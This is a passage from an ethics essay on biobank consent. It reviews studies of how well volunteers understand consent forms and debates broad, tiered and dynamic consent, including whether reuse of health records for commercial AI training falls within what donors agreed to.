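Beskow's team asked a panel of experts which facts a person must understand for biobank consent to be valid, and kept those on which at least 70% agreed. They turned these facts into a 21-item true/false quiz, which appears in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*. According to the panel, volunteers must know that some of their information might go into a database outside the biobank, that there is a small chance someone could trace it back to them, and that the biobank can't get back information it has already shared.

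Beskow, Lin and colleagues then ran a national online survey, reported in *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (2017). Within each of four levels of education, they randomly gave people either a traditional consent form or a simplified one. Everyone took the quiz, and anyone who got an item wrong reread that part of the form and answered a second version of the question. The simplified form did no worse than the traditional one, but it did no better among people with the least education, whom the team had expected it to help. Rereading raised scores in every group. People with higher scores were more willing to join a biobank, though it isn't clear from the survey whether understanding reassured them or keen people read more carefully.

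The average score was 83%, and only 20% of people got everything right. The sample was weighted to represent English-speaking American adults. Even after rereading, about a third missed something the experts had called essential. Participants were at home, had as much time as they liked, and weren't actually joining anything.

Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, tested people who had actually joined a biobank. Recruiters handed patients waiting for a doctor or a blood test a tablet with a consent form of about 1,200 words. Most of those who responded answered 11 questions from Beskow's quiz within days. The first round covered 114 people. The researchers then added six short statements to the end of the form, stressing the points people had missed, and tested 144 new volunteers. A further 201 answered after a single email.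 All three groups got just over half the questions right.

Between 76% and 80% knew they could leave the biobank, but only about a third knew it would collect information from their medical records. In the first round, 3% correctly rejected the statement that none of their genetic or health information would ever go into a database outside the biobank. When the wording changed to "shared outside of the Biobank", 8% and 12% correctly rejected it, even though the revised form repeated the correct information just before the signature.

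Only 12% got the sharing question right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The wording may be partly responsible, because the question asks people to reject a negative statement. But the same volunteers had little trouble rejecting "Once I sign up, I cannot leave the Biobank", so wording can't explain much of the gap. In Beskow's online survey, 43% got the sharing question right, so the rushed setting probably lowered the score but wasn't the only cause. About half of those invited in the main rounds replied, but only 16% of the email group did. If people who answer surveys pay more attention than people who don't, the true figures could be lower still. Yet the biobank's sharing was fairly modest, since it released samples only to researchers within the state, for projects that an ethics board had approved.

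Other studies found similar gaps. According to *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of earlier work, 54% of participants in an American genomic study couldn't correctly say with whom they had allowed sharing, and a quarter didn't remember signing a form. Fewer than a third of participants in a Swedish biobank knew that they could withdraw. This is much worse than Kasperbauer's result, so one biobank's figures are a poor guide to another's. In Uganda, almost half of the people interviewed for *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* believed that laboratories destroyed their samples straight after testing. In the small study *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish-Language Consent Materials for Biobanks*, readers of Spanish-language forms got 13 of 15 items right on average,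 but large-scale data sharing was among the items they most often missed.

### Whether better forms would help

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-written forms help people understand what they are agreeing to. They asked 334 American adults to imagine that they were patients considering a stroke-prevention trial, and randomly gave each person the real trial's 21-page form, a 14-page version with plainer words, tables and timelines, or a three-page version. Timers on each page kept people from skipping ahead, and nobody could look back while answering questions.

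Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3% of the questions right, against 65.7% for the original and 69.3% for the three-page form. Plain writing helped, but cutting the form to three pages removed most of the gain. About 95% of all participants said they felt well informed or very well informed, including readers of the original form, who scored lowest. Together with the Argentine study, this makes it hard to rely on people's own judgement that they have understood enough.

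Rewriting consent forms may improve understanding less in real trials. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* covered more than 4,000 people joining START, a trial of when to begin HIV treatment. Some sites used a concise form and others the standard one, and the median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with both. Staff at real sites explain the study aloud, which may even out differences between forms. Scores were also fairly high, so a concise form had less room to improve them.

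Commercial services don't usually have staff to explain their terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 American students to join a social network that didn't exist. Three-quarters chose a quick way to join that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service said that the company would share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses. They might read a hospital's form more carefully than the terms of a social network that looked harmless. But data brokers that get their files from apps depend on agreements much like the network's.

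### What the public expects

Unlike quizzes on what a form told people, surveys can show what people assume before they see one. Understanding Patient Data, a group that works on public confidence in health data, reviews British evidence in *A State of the Nation* (2026). In a 2023 poll of 7,100 people, 61% said they knew very little or nothing about how the National Health Service (NHS) uses data. In the group's own 2026 poll of 1,279 people, 40% were comfortable with the use of their health data, 11% were not, and 49% said it depended on the situation.

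This last group matters most for reuse. Their answer depends on who wants the data and why, and volunteers often can't know either when they first share it. Asked about partners who might help the NHS make better use of patient data, 46% supported working with universities and 35% with technology companies. Only about a third supported using AI tools to free up doctors' and nurses' time. That question wasn't about training models on patients' records, and someone could easily support one and reject the other. In the same poll, 34% worried about uses of their data that they wouldn't support, and 30% about companies being involved.

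People are also unsure what they have already chosen. In each of three polls, one in four respondents said they had opted out of sharing health data. England's official register showed an opt-out rate of 5.7% in June 2026. Understanding Patient Data warns against a direct comparison, since its polls covered the whole United Kingdom and the register records only one of several ways to opt out. Even so, some respondents probably believe they have opted out when no record of it exists.

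Surveys of this kind measure acceptance in the abstract. They can show that a biobank shouldn't assume its volunteers are happy to supply data to technology companies, but neither a 35% nor a 90% approval rate establishes what Ruth permitted.

### From poor understanding to invalid consent

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that poor understanding doesn't necessarily make consent like these people's invalid. *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (Sreenivasan, 2007) describes the standard view that consent to a study is invalid if the person doesn't understand the information researchers normally disclose. He thinks this view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and makes researchers solely responsible for whether participants understand. Most importantly, it would force many otherwise ethical studies to close, because misunderstanding is so common.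 Tam's averages support the claim that misunderstanding is common. Only 62.4% of trial participants were free of the "therapeutic misconception", meaning that the others didn't see that the treatment might not work for them.

This argument defends a lower standard for consent because a higher one would have unacceptable consequences, so it depends on the studies being ethical in every other respect. That is plausible for a trial that an ethics committee has approved, but less so for a data broker's customers, who often face no such review. It is much less obvious that anything morally important would be lost if those customers had to stop using data from people who never understood that brokers would get it. Someone could also accept that the studies should continue but deny that consent justifies them. They would then agree with the writers who defend research on medical records without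 consent because it carries little risk and benefits the public.

Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring understanding of "understanding"*, took the survey results back to Beskow's expert panel and asked what should happen to people who still got an essential item wrong after rereading. For several items, more than 30% of the panel now said that these people should be allowed to join anyway, so the earlier consensus was gone. "We all kinda backed down," one panellist said. In interviews with roughly half the panel, over three-quarters supported some minimum level of understanding, but about half would still enrol people who fell below it. They cited the low risk of biobank research, the other safeguards, the value of the research, and respect for people who had decided they knew enough.

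Beskow and Weinfurt suggest that treating understanding as an aspiration may fit real decisions better. The interviews were few and the proportions are rough, but the experts' reversal is still informative. A few panellists objected that the number of people who miss a fact has no bearing on whether they need it, which seems right. If knowing about outside databases mattered before the survey, it mattered afterwards too. The results might show that the experts required too much understanding at first, or only that continuing to require it would be impractical.

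Millum and Bromwich give a better reason to set the bar below full comprehension. They argue that what researchers must disclose and what participants must understand are separate requirements. A biobank should give volunteers a telephone number for questions, for instance, but it would be strange to say that a volunteer who forgets there is a number never consented to the blood test. On this view, a poor quiz score can't by itself show that consent failed, because that depends on which questions the person got wrong.

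*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people must grasp what they are consenting to, even if they imagine the details wrongly. One of Beskow's panellists said that somebody who doesn't realise a needle is coming probably shouldn't have one stuck in them. For data, the question is whether "my information will leave this biobank" is a detail people can get wrong or part of what they are agreeing to.

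Consent given with a poor understanding of data sharing can be valid for one user of the data and not for another. A volunteer who thinks that her data will never leave the building has still let the biobank study her blood, but she hasn't knowingly let anyone else have the data. The biobank could then carry on, while the repository and everyone who received the data after it could not rely on her consent. In the overlap model, *R* would be smaller than the form suggests.

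A biobank could reply that its form mentioned sharing and that people are responsible for what they sign. Dougherty's evidential account partly supports this reply, because what someone publicly agrees to can outweigh a private assumption. But on the same account, it also matters what evidence the biobank has. Before testing anyone, a biobank could reasonably treat a signature as a sign that the volunteer accepted outside sharing. Once it learns that 3% to 12% of its volunteers answered the question about outside sharing correctly, the signature is poor evidence that any particular person meant to allow it. Sreenivasan's point about shared responsibility still has some weight, since volunteers could have read the statements at the end of the form. It has less weight when recruiters approach people who are waiting to see a doctor, and one volunteer described feeling very rushed.

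Some volunteers may not want the details. Several told Kasperbauer and colleagues that they didn't read closely because they trusted their doctor or the health system. Kasperbauer and colleagues think this may be acceptable for low-risk research, where people could decide how much to know and how much to leave to institutions they trust. That seems reasonable for decisions volunteers know they are leaving to the biobank. Someone who says "use it for whatever research you think best" doesn't need a list of projects. But someone who thinks the data will stay with the biobank can't be delegating the choice of recipients, because she doesn't know there is a choice. Understanding Patient Data warns that organisations can't assume people's trust in the NHS extends to its commercial partners. There is even less reason to assume it extends to a data broker several steps away.

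### What a volunteer would need to know about onward transfer

If consent requires at least a grasp of the kind of use being permitted, we can identify which facts about a reuse chain a person must understand. The table below is one way to apply that standard. Each fact changes who may do what with Ruth's data, and the last column gives the studies' findings.

| What Ruth would need to grasp | Why it changes what she permits | Evidence on whether people grasp it |
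|---|---|---|
| Copies of her data will go to other organisations | Otherwise she permits only the biobank's own work | 43% online, 3–12% of real volunteers |
| What kinds of organisation may get them, including companies | Her answer may differ for a university and an insurer | 54% in one American study couldn't say correctly |
| Whether recipients may pass copies on | This turns one transfer into a chain | Not among the 21 items in Beskow's quiz |
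| Roughly which purposes are allowed | "Research" and "any lawful purpose" are different permissions | The quiz asks only about "future research" |
| Leaving won't bring back copies already given out | Her right to leave is weaker than it sounds | In the full quiz, but Kasperbauer and colleagues didn't use the item |

The last row affects how to interpret the most encouraging result in these studies, that about three-quarters of participants know they can leave. In a drug trial, leaving lets them stop taking the drug, which is most of what withdrawal needs to achieve. For Ruth, knowing she can leave could make things worse if she wrongly concludes that she can also get her data back, because she might then share more freely. The expert panel's statement on leaving covered both the right to leave and this limit on it, and Beskow's team split the statement into two quiz items, 19 and 20. Kasperbauer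 and colleagues shortened the quiz to 11 items and kept only item 19, on the right to leave, so their result can't show how many volunteers understood its limits.

The quiz does not cover the third row. The experts required volunteers to know that their data might enter an outside database, but not that the database's operator might license the data to somebody else. The omission is understandable because the experts were thinking about biobanks that send files to researchers under agreements. Still, a volunteer could get all 21 items right without knowing that a company might sell a product built on her record.

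Ruth wouldn't need to know the names of the recipients, which nobody could list in advance, or how the files are encrypted. She also wouldn't need to understand neural networks, just as a heart patient doesn't need to understand the statistics in a drug study. Whether she would need to know that someone might train a model on her data depends on whether training is another way of doing heart research or a different kind of use. If it is a different kind, the developer couldn't rely on any score on the existing quiz, because none of the questions mentions training.

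## Broad consent: one agreement for unknown future uses

Most biobanks rely on broad consent, because nobody can describe future studies when volunteers sign. Volunteers agree to a field of research and to a way of making decisions about it, and let other people choose the individual studies. Ruth's form, which covered "research into heart disease", is fairly narrow. Many forms cover "health-related research" in general.

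### How broad consent works

Hansson, Dillner and colleagues (2006), in *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, place broad consent on a scale between specific consent and blanket consent, which sets no limit on the purpose of the research. A form that excludes nothing is therefore not broad consent in their sense. In practice it works roughly like this:

1. When the volunteer enrols, staff explain the biobank's field and aims, and who will decide about future studies. Mikkelsen and colleagues describe these explanations as assurances, and the volunteer's agreement depends on them.
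2. When a researcher asks for files, an ethics committee checks that the study falls within the field and meets the other rules for research. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board. Nobody asks the volunteer again.
3. The biobank tells volunteers what researchers are doing with the files.
4. A volunteer who dislikes what she learns can withdraw.

Writers disagree about how much of this is essential. Hansson and colleagues require ethics review, safe handling of personal information and a right to withdraw, but not continuing communication. A group of bioethicists at a US National Institutes of Health workshop did include it, "as far as possible", according to Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2015). The workshop's version seems better, because a volunteer who hears nothing for ten years has nothing to prompt her to use her right to withdraw. *Participatory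 Disease Surveillance Systems*, an ethical framework for tracking outbreaks with data that the public supplies, adds that researchers should ask people for consent again when the research changes.

### Its standing in law and professional codes

In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally supported research on people. *Understanding Broad Consent* explains that researchers once had to get consent for each study or ask a review board to waive it. The rule's 2018 revision added broad consent as a third option, but only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information or samples. Broad consent may last indefinitely.

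American researchers can often avoid the whole procedure by removing the identifiers from samples and records. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) point out in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that researchers may then use the material without notice, consent or outside oversight.

The European position is somewhat stricter. Recital 33, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, supports consent to areas of scientific research without using the term "broad consent". The EDPB clarified in 2021 that researchers can't rely on such consent to use health data for any kind of unspecified future research. They can rely on it for different projects within a stated scope, with additional safeguards. Rothstein and colleagues conclude that broad consent in the EU can't amount to blanket consent.

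Professional codes take a similar position. The Declaration of Taipei (2016), issued by the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, lets people agree to multiple and indefinite uses of what a biobank holds. They must first be told about the governance, the rules of access and, where relevant, commercial use and transfers to other institutions. The 2024 revision of the association's general code for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki, applies these requirements to biobanks and makes an ethics committee responsible for monitoring their ongoing use. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a body set up by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, accept broad consent for unspecified future use where governance is adequate.

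These codes aren't binding law, and they were written for doctors and researchers. A company that licenses a merged file may never have heard of them. They still show what the medical profession thinks makes broad consent acceptable, and every version includes some form of oversight.

### The case for letting others decide

The debate about whether broad consent is informed depends on which information a volunteer needs. *Ethics and biobanks*, a later paper from Hansson's team, argues that critics who insist on specific information assume the point in dispute. If a group of studies shares the same essential risks and benefits, general information may be enough. If two hundred heart studies could use Ruth's file, and each would have a statistician analyze coded data, reading all two hundred summaries would tell her little more about her own risk than reading one.

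The philosopher Mark Sheehan argued in 2011 that people can validly choose to let others decide for them. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, recall his example of a diner who asks a friend to order for them. The diner doesn't know what will arrive but has made a perfectly good decision. They need other information, such as how the friend will choose, what values will guide the choice and what it should achieve. On this view, someone who gives broad consent consents to governance and has to understand that governance.

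Sheehan and colleagues also ask who should decide what the options are. Customers in a sandwich shop rightly choose their own fillings, but airline passengers decide only whether to board and can't change the destination once the plane has started to taxi. Research is closer to the flight, they think, because future patients would suffer if researchers had to redesign studies around each participant's changing wishes. The comparison is weak on withdrawal, because leaving one record out of next year's studies usually does little harm, whereas turning a plane round for one passenger disrupts everyone else's trip. Their argument doesn't depend on this part of the comparison, though, since they keep a right to withdraw from future research.

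*Dynamic consent*, a 2024 paper on the rival model in which people can change their choices over time, notes that valid consent must be sufficiently informed. If broad consent never meets that standard, a biobank must turn away people who want to give it, even those who understand that they are leaving the details to others. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports the related objection that banning broad consent is paternalistic.

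This defence works only if volunteers know that they are delegating, and the quiz results suggest that many don't.

### The case against

Hofmann's *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* criticizes the conditions Hansson and colleagues set for broad consent. Safe handling is hard to promise when nobody knows what the information will reveal or who will want it. After the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh was murdered, investigators identified her killer with material from a biobank meant for diagnosing disease. The right to withdraw is of little use to people who don't know they are enrolled, and withdrawal may be impossible once data have spread to many places.

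Hofmann doubts ethics committees too. A Norwegian project that began in 2001 tested newborns for genes linked to type 1 diabetes. Children who had the genes were to give monthly stool samples for three years, and researchers would follow them for fifteen. The regional committee approved the project, which turned out to breach the country's rules on genetic testing. According to Hofmann, the researchers considered the information risks controversial, but the committee did not. This one case doesn't show that committees generally fail, but it does show that approval alone doesn't guarantee that a project follows the rules.

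Hofmann also distinguishes liberty from autonomy. A person may be at liberty to waive every protection, but an autonomous choice requires understanding. Hansson's team defends broad consent but rejects blanket consent, even though, by its own reasoning, blanket consent would respect autonomy more. One of its reasons is that blanket consent might let commercial or political projects use up important samples. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so this worry doesn't apply directly to data.

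Hofmann still accepts that people may authorise research on limited knowledge if a third party assesses it and they can withdraw. Hofmann mainly objects to calling this consent, because the word suggests that the ethical questions are settled. This position is closer to Sheehan's than the titles of their papers imply. Whether this is called consent or authorisation, Ruth has given certain people the power to decide, and a developer needs their decision.

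Karlsen, Solbakk and Holm, in *Ethical Endgames*, make a criticism that applies more directly to reuse chains. Health registries traditionally stayed separate, and researchers linked them only temporarily for defined purposes. Networks of genomic biobanks make the links permanent, and their designers aim for easy transfer and access instead of checks and balances. Karlsen and colleagues think broad consent supports this by turning confidentiality from a right into a technical risk that coding can manage. They also object that donors come to see health and commercial benefits as the same thing. The essay is polemical and contains little evidence of harm to donors, but its point about design matters here because a committee can't easily supervise a system designed to move data away from it.

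Other critics focus on control. According to *Evaluating models of consent*, the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield holds that respecting self-determination means giving people control over their data. The paper replies that regular public information and a right to withdraw might give them enough control. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, expect disputes to grow as people worry about commercialisation and claim continuing rights over their samples.

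A person may also have moral objections to a use that falls within the stated field. Someone might gladly donate cells for medicine but object to their use in brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells that share some features of the brain. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* reports that many people oppose broad consent for such work. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study on reusing medical data, one participant said they didn't know enough about what was happening to make a good decision. Interviews can't show how common that view is, but they suggest that a general description doesn't satisfy everyone.

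### The 2025 reassessment of open-ended consent

Rothstein and colleagues focus on consent that never expires. They imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample and lets researchers see her current and future health records. Years later, those records include information about mental illness, substance use or domestic violence. She might now refuse, but nobody asks. She has the right to withdraw, but it is up to her to remember the agreement, and she has probably forgotten what she signed.

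American and European law largely allow open-ended consent. An American authorisation for research use of health records can give its expiry date as "none". Rothstein and colleagues found no European country that explicitly limits the duration of access after consent. The consent form for UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers, covers use even after a participant's incapacity or death. The new European Health Data Space, an EU framework for reusing electronic health records, limits each permit to ten years, but a user can ask for ten more.

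Rothstein and colleagues propose limiting access to new identifiable records to a set period, such as five years, and then asking for consent again. Researchers may object that they will lose touch with some people and that others will refuse. Rothstein and colleagues reply that the samples and older records would remain available for people who can't be found, and that scientific inconvenience can't override the right to stop taking part. They treat the loss rather lightly, since people who renew may differ from people who don't, the problem Porsdam Mann and colleagues found with consent to research on records.

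In a reuse chain, the proposal's main limit is that it applies only to future records. It would stop new entries from reaching the biobank, but it wouldn't affect the copy of Ruth's file that the company already has. The company also couldn't ask her to renew her consent, because it doesn't know who she is.

### When the data leave the committee's reach

Broad consent changes what the overlap model's set *R* contains. Write *F* for the uses that fall within the stated field and *A* for the uses that the committee has approved. If Ruth agreed to research in that field subject to the committee's decisions, then

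$$R = F \cap A$$

A heart study that the committee never saw is in *F* but not in *A*, so Ruth hasn't permitted it, even if it is exactly the kind of study she had in mind. The committee is the only one in the chain that can add to *A*, which it does by approving more studies. A later holder who needs permission for a new use within the field can therefore go to the committee instead of finding Ruth.

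A developer might answer that review is a separate safeguard, not part of the permission. On that view, an unreviewed heart study would break the biobank's rules but stay within Ruth's consent. The wording of a particular form might support this. But it is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's defence of broad consent, which depends on the volunteer knowing who would decide. Without that decider, the original objection returns, that she agreed to something nobody had described to her.

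Sheehan and colleagues compare joining a study to marriage, which also commits people to an uncertain future. But people know whom they are marrying. Ruth knew the biobank but not the company or the developer, and the people she trusted to choose on her behalf don't know what either of them is doing.

Delegation can pass through more than one body. The biobank's committee could approve a transfer to a repository with its own committee, provided Ruth's form allowed it and the new committee applied the same purposes. Sheehan and colleagues want governing bodies to follow the original account of a project's purpose, and they list changes to the data access approach as a reason to ask participants again. Letting a broker redistribute files without review looks like such a change, so by their standard somebody should have asked Ruth again.

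Committees struggle to track data even in ordinary science. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 2,663 biobanks in which 41% of the publications that used a biobank did not cite it. Companies that train models needn't publish anything. Merging data makes oversight harder still because each biobank has its own committee. A developer with records from thirty biobanks would need thirty approvals, or approval from one body that all thirty had accepted.

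One solution is to have researchers work on the records where they are kept. Under the European Health Data Space, public bodies will issue permits, and users will work in secure computing environments that restrict downloads of individual records. The rules forbid some uses, including sorting people by risk for insurance. Grech and Pace (2026), in *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe*, warn that such an environment controls where computing happens and what leaves, but can't determine whether a use fits the consent under which a biobank collected a sample. Two national bodies could reach different answers about the same data.

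In AI training, a developer might leave every record inside the secure environment but still want to take the trained model out. Once the weights are outside, other firms can fine-tune them for purposes the committee never considered. The committee would have to assess the model's likely uses before releasing it and attach conditions that later firms must follow.

### Whether "health-related research" covers a commercial model

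UK Biobank's stated purpose is to support research intended to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and to promote health throughout society. In *Consent and its discontents*, Barn (2025) argues that some approved projects don't fit this purpose. Insurance firms have used the data to train risk-prediction algorithms, and consumer genetic-testing companies have had access. Research on genes and cognitive ability later contributed to scores that companies use to screen embryos for predicted "intelligence".

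Barn argues that volunteers' consent may not have been valid, because the information they received illustrated health research with disease and treatment, so they were unlikely to foresee uses such as the insurers'. Even if the consent was valid, Barn adds, such uses arguably fall outside the stated purpose. Barn infers what volunteers understood from documents, not from a survey. The first argument still has some force on Dougherty's evidential account, because the examples in a leaflet are part of the evidence about what a signature meant.

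Commercial involvement alone doesn't put a project outside the phrase. UK Biobank openly gives approved company researchers access to its data, and drug firms routinely turn medical research into products. The purpose of the work matters more. A model that helps doctors find people at risk of a heart attack serves prevention, but an insurer's model may use the same blood measurements to predict the same heart attacks in order to set premiums. If it were enough for the insurer to argue that better pricing encourages healthier habits, almost any use of medical data would count as promoting health, and the stated field would exclude very little.

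"Research" also doesn't cover all training. A team that trains a model to learn which measurements predict heart failure, then tests it and reports the results, is doing research by any ordinary standard. A company that retrains a finished product every month to keep customers is mostly maintaining the product. Many projects mix the two, so broad consent needs somebody to judge each case. A general model that estimates the risk of many diseases might well count as health-related research under UK Biobank's wording, but Ruth's narrower form wouldn't cover most of it.

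The independence of whoever approves new uses matters as much as the wording of the consent. UK Biobank once had a separate Ethics and Governance Council to check that research served its aims and the public interest. Barn reports that an in-house ethics committee has replaced it, and that an in-house access committee makes the key decisions. Barn objects to uses that UK Biobank approved, which is a separate problem from the breach of its data agreements. Barn also notes that UK Biobank's legal grounds for processing data are legitimate interests and public interest, not consent. An approved project could therefore be lawful and still exceed what volunteers agreed to.

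### Ethics committees for companies and assemblies of citizens

Andreotta and colleagues propose ethics review of technology companies' data policies, which would give commercial chains the committee they usually lack. The committee could stop a developer from using health records to price insurance. It would also protect people whom consent can't protect, such as the customers in the Target case.

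It would find consent harder to judge, because it would need Ruth's original form as well as the developer's licence. It would also struggle to be independent if the company chose and paid its members. University researchers usually need ethics approval to run a study, whereas a company could ignore an unwelcome opinion unless the law made it binding.

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose that members of the public make the decision through "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers of such assemblies typically select 30 to 200 members by lottery to match the population. A consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss a proposed use of data, and accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest that it should pass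 on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

Their main example closely resembles a reuse chain. A start-up offers to pay online platforms for users' images to train a generative AI model. The platforms would share images only from people who had agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The assembly includes people who never uploaded anything, since they may appear in others' photographs. It refuses because users couldn't have foreseen this technology when they agreed.

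Kyi and colleagues imagined this assembly through speculative design, a method for working out possible futures in detail, and asked one outside expert on citizens' assemblies to check that the scenarios were realistic. They wrote the verdict themselves, so it is not evidence of what real members would decide. The real assemblies they cite suggest that randomly chosen people can deliberate well on complicated questions, but none of those assemblies was deciding whether to permit the use of particular people's data.

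Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that collective decisions reduce individual autonomy, that companies might try to influence members, and that the model fits poorly with the GDPR's requirement for specific consent. They suggest letting individuals opt out, or having assemblies set defaults that each person could accept or change.

Whether these proposals preserve consent depends on whether the person agreed to let the body decide. Ruth's neighbours can't consent to an operation on her, however carefully they deliberate, and a hundred strangers can't waive her rights over her medical record. Kyi and colleagues compare assemblies to elections and trade unions, but laws bind people who voted against them, so a law's authority doesn't come from each person's consent. If an assembly approved the use of Ruth's file without asking her, its approval might give the developer a good justification, much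 as public benefit and low risk can justify research on old records, but it would be a substitute for her consent. An opt-out wouldn't change that if she never heard about the assembly.

The same assembly could preserve consent if a biobank named it in advance. Ruth's form might say that a panel of volunteers and members of the public will decide on any commercial or AI use of her file, wherever the file is, and that recipients must accept its decisions. Her agreement would then cover the uses the panel approved within the stated field, just as it covers an ethics committee's approvals. The biobank would have to ask people who have already signed whether they accept the new arrangement, so it needs a way to reach them.

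## Tiered, dynamic and meta-consent: choosing and being asked again

A biobank that can still reach its volunteers can let them make some decisions themselves instead of leaving every one to a committee. With tiered consent, people choose from a list of possible uses when they join. With dynamic consent, they have an online account where they hear about new research, answer new questions and change old answers. With meta-consent, the biobank asks them how they want to be asked. Any of these would give a later holder of Ruth's file more precise guidance than "research into heart disease", if her answers reached that holder.

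### Tiered consent

*Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*, a review about including people with intellectual disabilities in research on health records, describes a typical menu that lets people allow use of their data for the current study only, for later studies of a particular condition, or without limit. If Ruth had chosen from such a menu, the biobank would have stored her choice with her record, and *R* in the overlap model would be whatever falls within the categories she ticked. The biobank could include her record in a new use that fits one of those categories without contacting her, but for any other use it would have to leave her record out or ask her again.

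*To share or not to share* (2011) reports a randomised trial of how such menus affect what people choose. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston ran it with 323 adults who joined one of six genome studies in 2008 and 2009. They gave 110 people a traditional form, 103 a binary form and 110 a tiered form, each offering a different amount of choice about data sharing. At a follow-up visit, staff explained all three forms to everyone and let people change their decisions.

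Before the explanation, 83.9% had chosen public release. Afterwards, 53.1% chose it, 33.1% preferred a database with controlled access, and 13.7% refused any sharing. Only one person declined to join a genome study because of worries about sharing. The combined figures don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the visit also gave some people options that their first form had lacked. Either way, the first answers poorly predicted what people wanted once they had heard all the options.

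Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014) write in *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* that more than half of the participants surveyed had forgotten who they had agreed to share their data with, or hadn't realised that public release lets anyone on the internet use it. Most of these participants were quite ill and trusted their doctors.

Pereira and colleagues also describe a cancer biobank in Texas that checked participants' understanding before it released anything publicly. It offered public release to 194 people, and 122 accepted. Staff then taught 37 of those 122 what public release involves and tested them on it. Fourteen changed their minds, and 19 of the other 23 understood well enough for the biobank to go ahead. So only about half of the 37 still wanted public release and understood it. The group was small, and Pereira and colleagues admit that the procedure takes a lot of time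 and money.

A menu might also affect whether people join. The Electronic Medical Records and Genomics Network, a group of American health systems, tested this in a survey about an imaginary biobank, which 13,000 of 82,328 eligible people (16%) completed. Each read one of three descriptions: tiered consent with controlled sharing, broad consent with controlled sharing, or broad consent with open sharing. After weighting to match the population, about 66% said they would join, whichever description they had read. The researchers had expected the more restrictive arrangements to attract more people. However, those who didn't complete the survey may be less keen on research.

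Kaufman, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of U.S Adults’ Opinions*, did find a difference. They showed each of 2,601 American adults one of eight descriptions, chosen at random, of how a planned national health study might ask for consent. Under broad consent, 64% would share their samples and information, compared with 72% if researchers asked about each study, 75% with a menu and 73% with dynamic consent. But the gap essentially disappeared in versions that promised a website showing which studies were using people's information and what each had learned. This suggests that some of the resistance to broad consent comes from not being told what happens afterwards.

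None of these results shows that people have no preference between consent models. The two surveys showed each person only one arrangement and asked for a yes or no. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review, which found that Americans supported broad consent only when it was the only option offered. A biobank can therefore recruit well under broad consent even if many of its volunteers would have preferred a choice.

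The best argument for tiers is that people often object to only one or two things. *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* describes a study in which 1,246 patients recorded their sharing choices on forms that were either opt-in or opt-out, and either simple or detailed. According to UC San Diego, more than 67% would share everything with researchers at their own institution, and fewer would do so with other nonprofit institutions or with companies. Many respondents would withhold only a few items. An all-or-nothing form would make these people either share those items too or share nothing.

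The main weakness of a menu is that it lists only the uses its designers thought of. A volunteer who ticked "heart disease" and "diabetes" ten years ago said nothing about a general risk model, so the biobank must again interpret her words. Menus also create work for whoever holds the data. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 different sets of answers, and each holder in a chain would have to keep the right set with each record. If the company merges files and loses track of the answers, the only safe assumption is that everyone ticked as little as possible.

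### Dynamic consent

Jane Kaye and colleagues set out the best-known version of the model in *Dynamic consent*, having developed it with three Oxford biobanks in the EnCoRe project (2008–2012). Participants log in to a personal page that shows how researchers are using their samples and data. They can agree to a wide range of research, ask for a separate request each time, or set different rules for different kinds of study. They can also pause messages, for instance when an illness gets worse. When a new study comes up, the software selects people whose settings allow it and contacts those who want to be asked. Participants can opt out of one type of research and stay in the biobank.

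The handling of people's recorded answers matters most in a reuse chain. Kaye and colleagues propose "sticky policies", machine-readable conditions that software attaches to the data using encryption. When the biobank shares a file, the conditions go with it, so a third party knows what the person allowed. They also suggest homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, so a user can get results without seeing the records.

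If this had existed for Ruth's file, the developer would have received her own terms along with the company's licence, and the repository's looser wording wouldn't have misled anyone. But the conditions bind only holders whose software enforces them. Anyone with a decrypted copy outside the system can ignore them.

The longest-running example is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, which has used dynamic consent in a rural valley in northern Italy since 2011. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that Italian privacy rules from 2003 required specific consent and fresh consent for new studies, which ruled out the broad consent used by other European biobanks.

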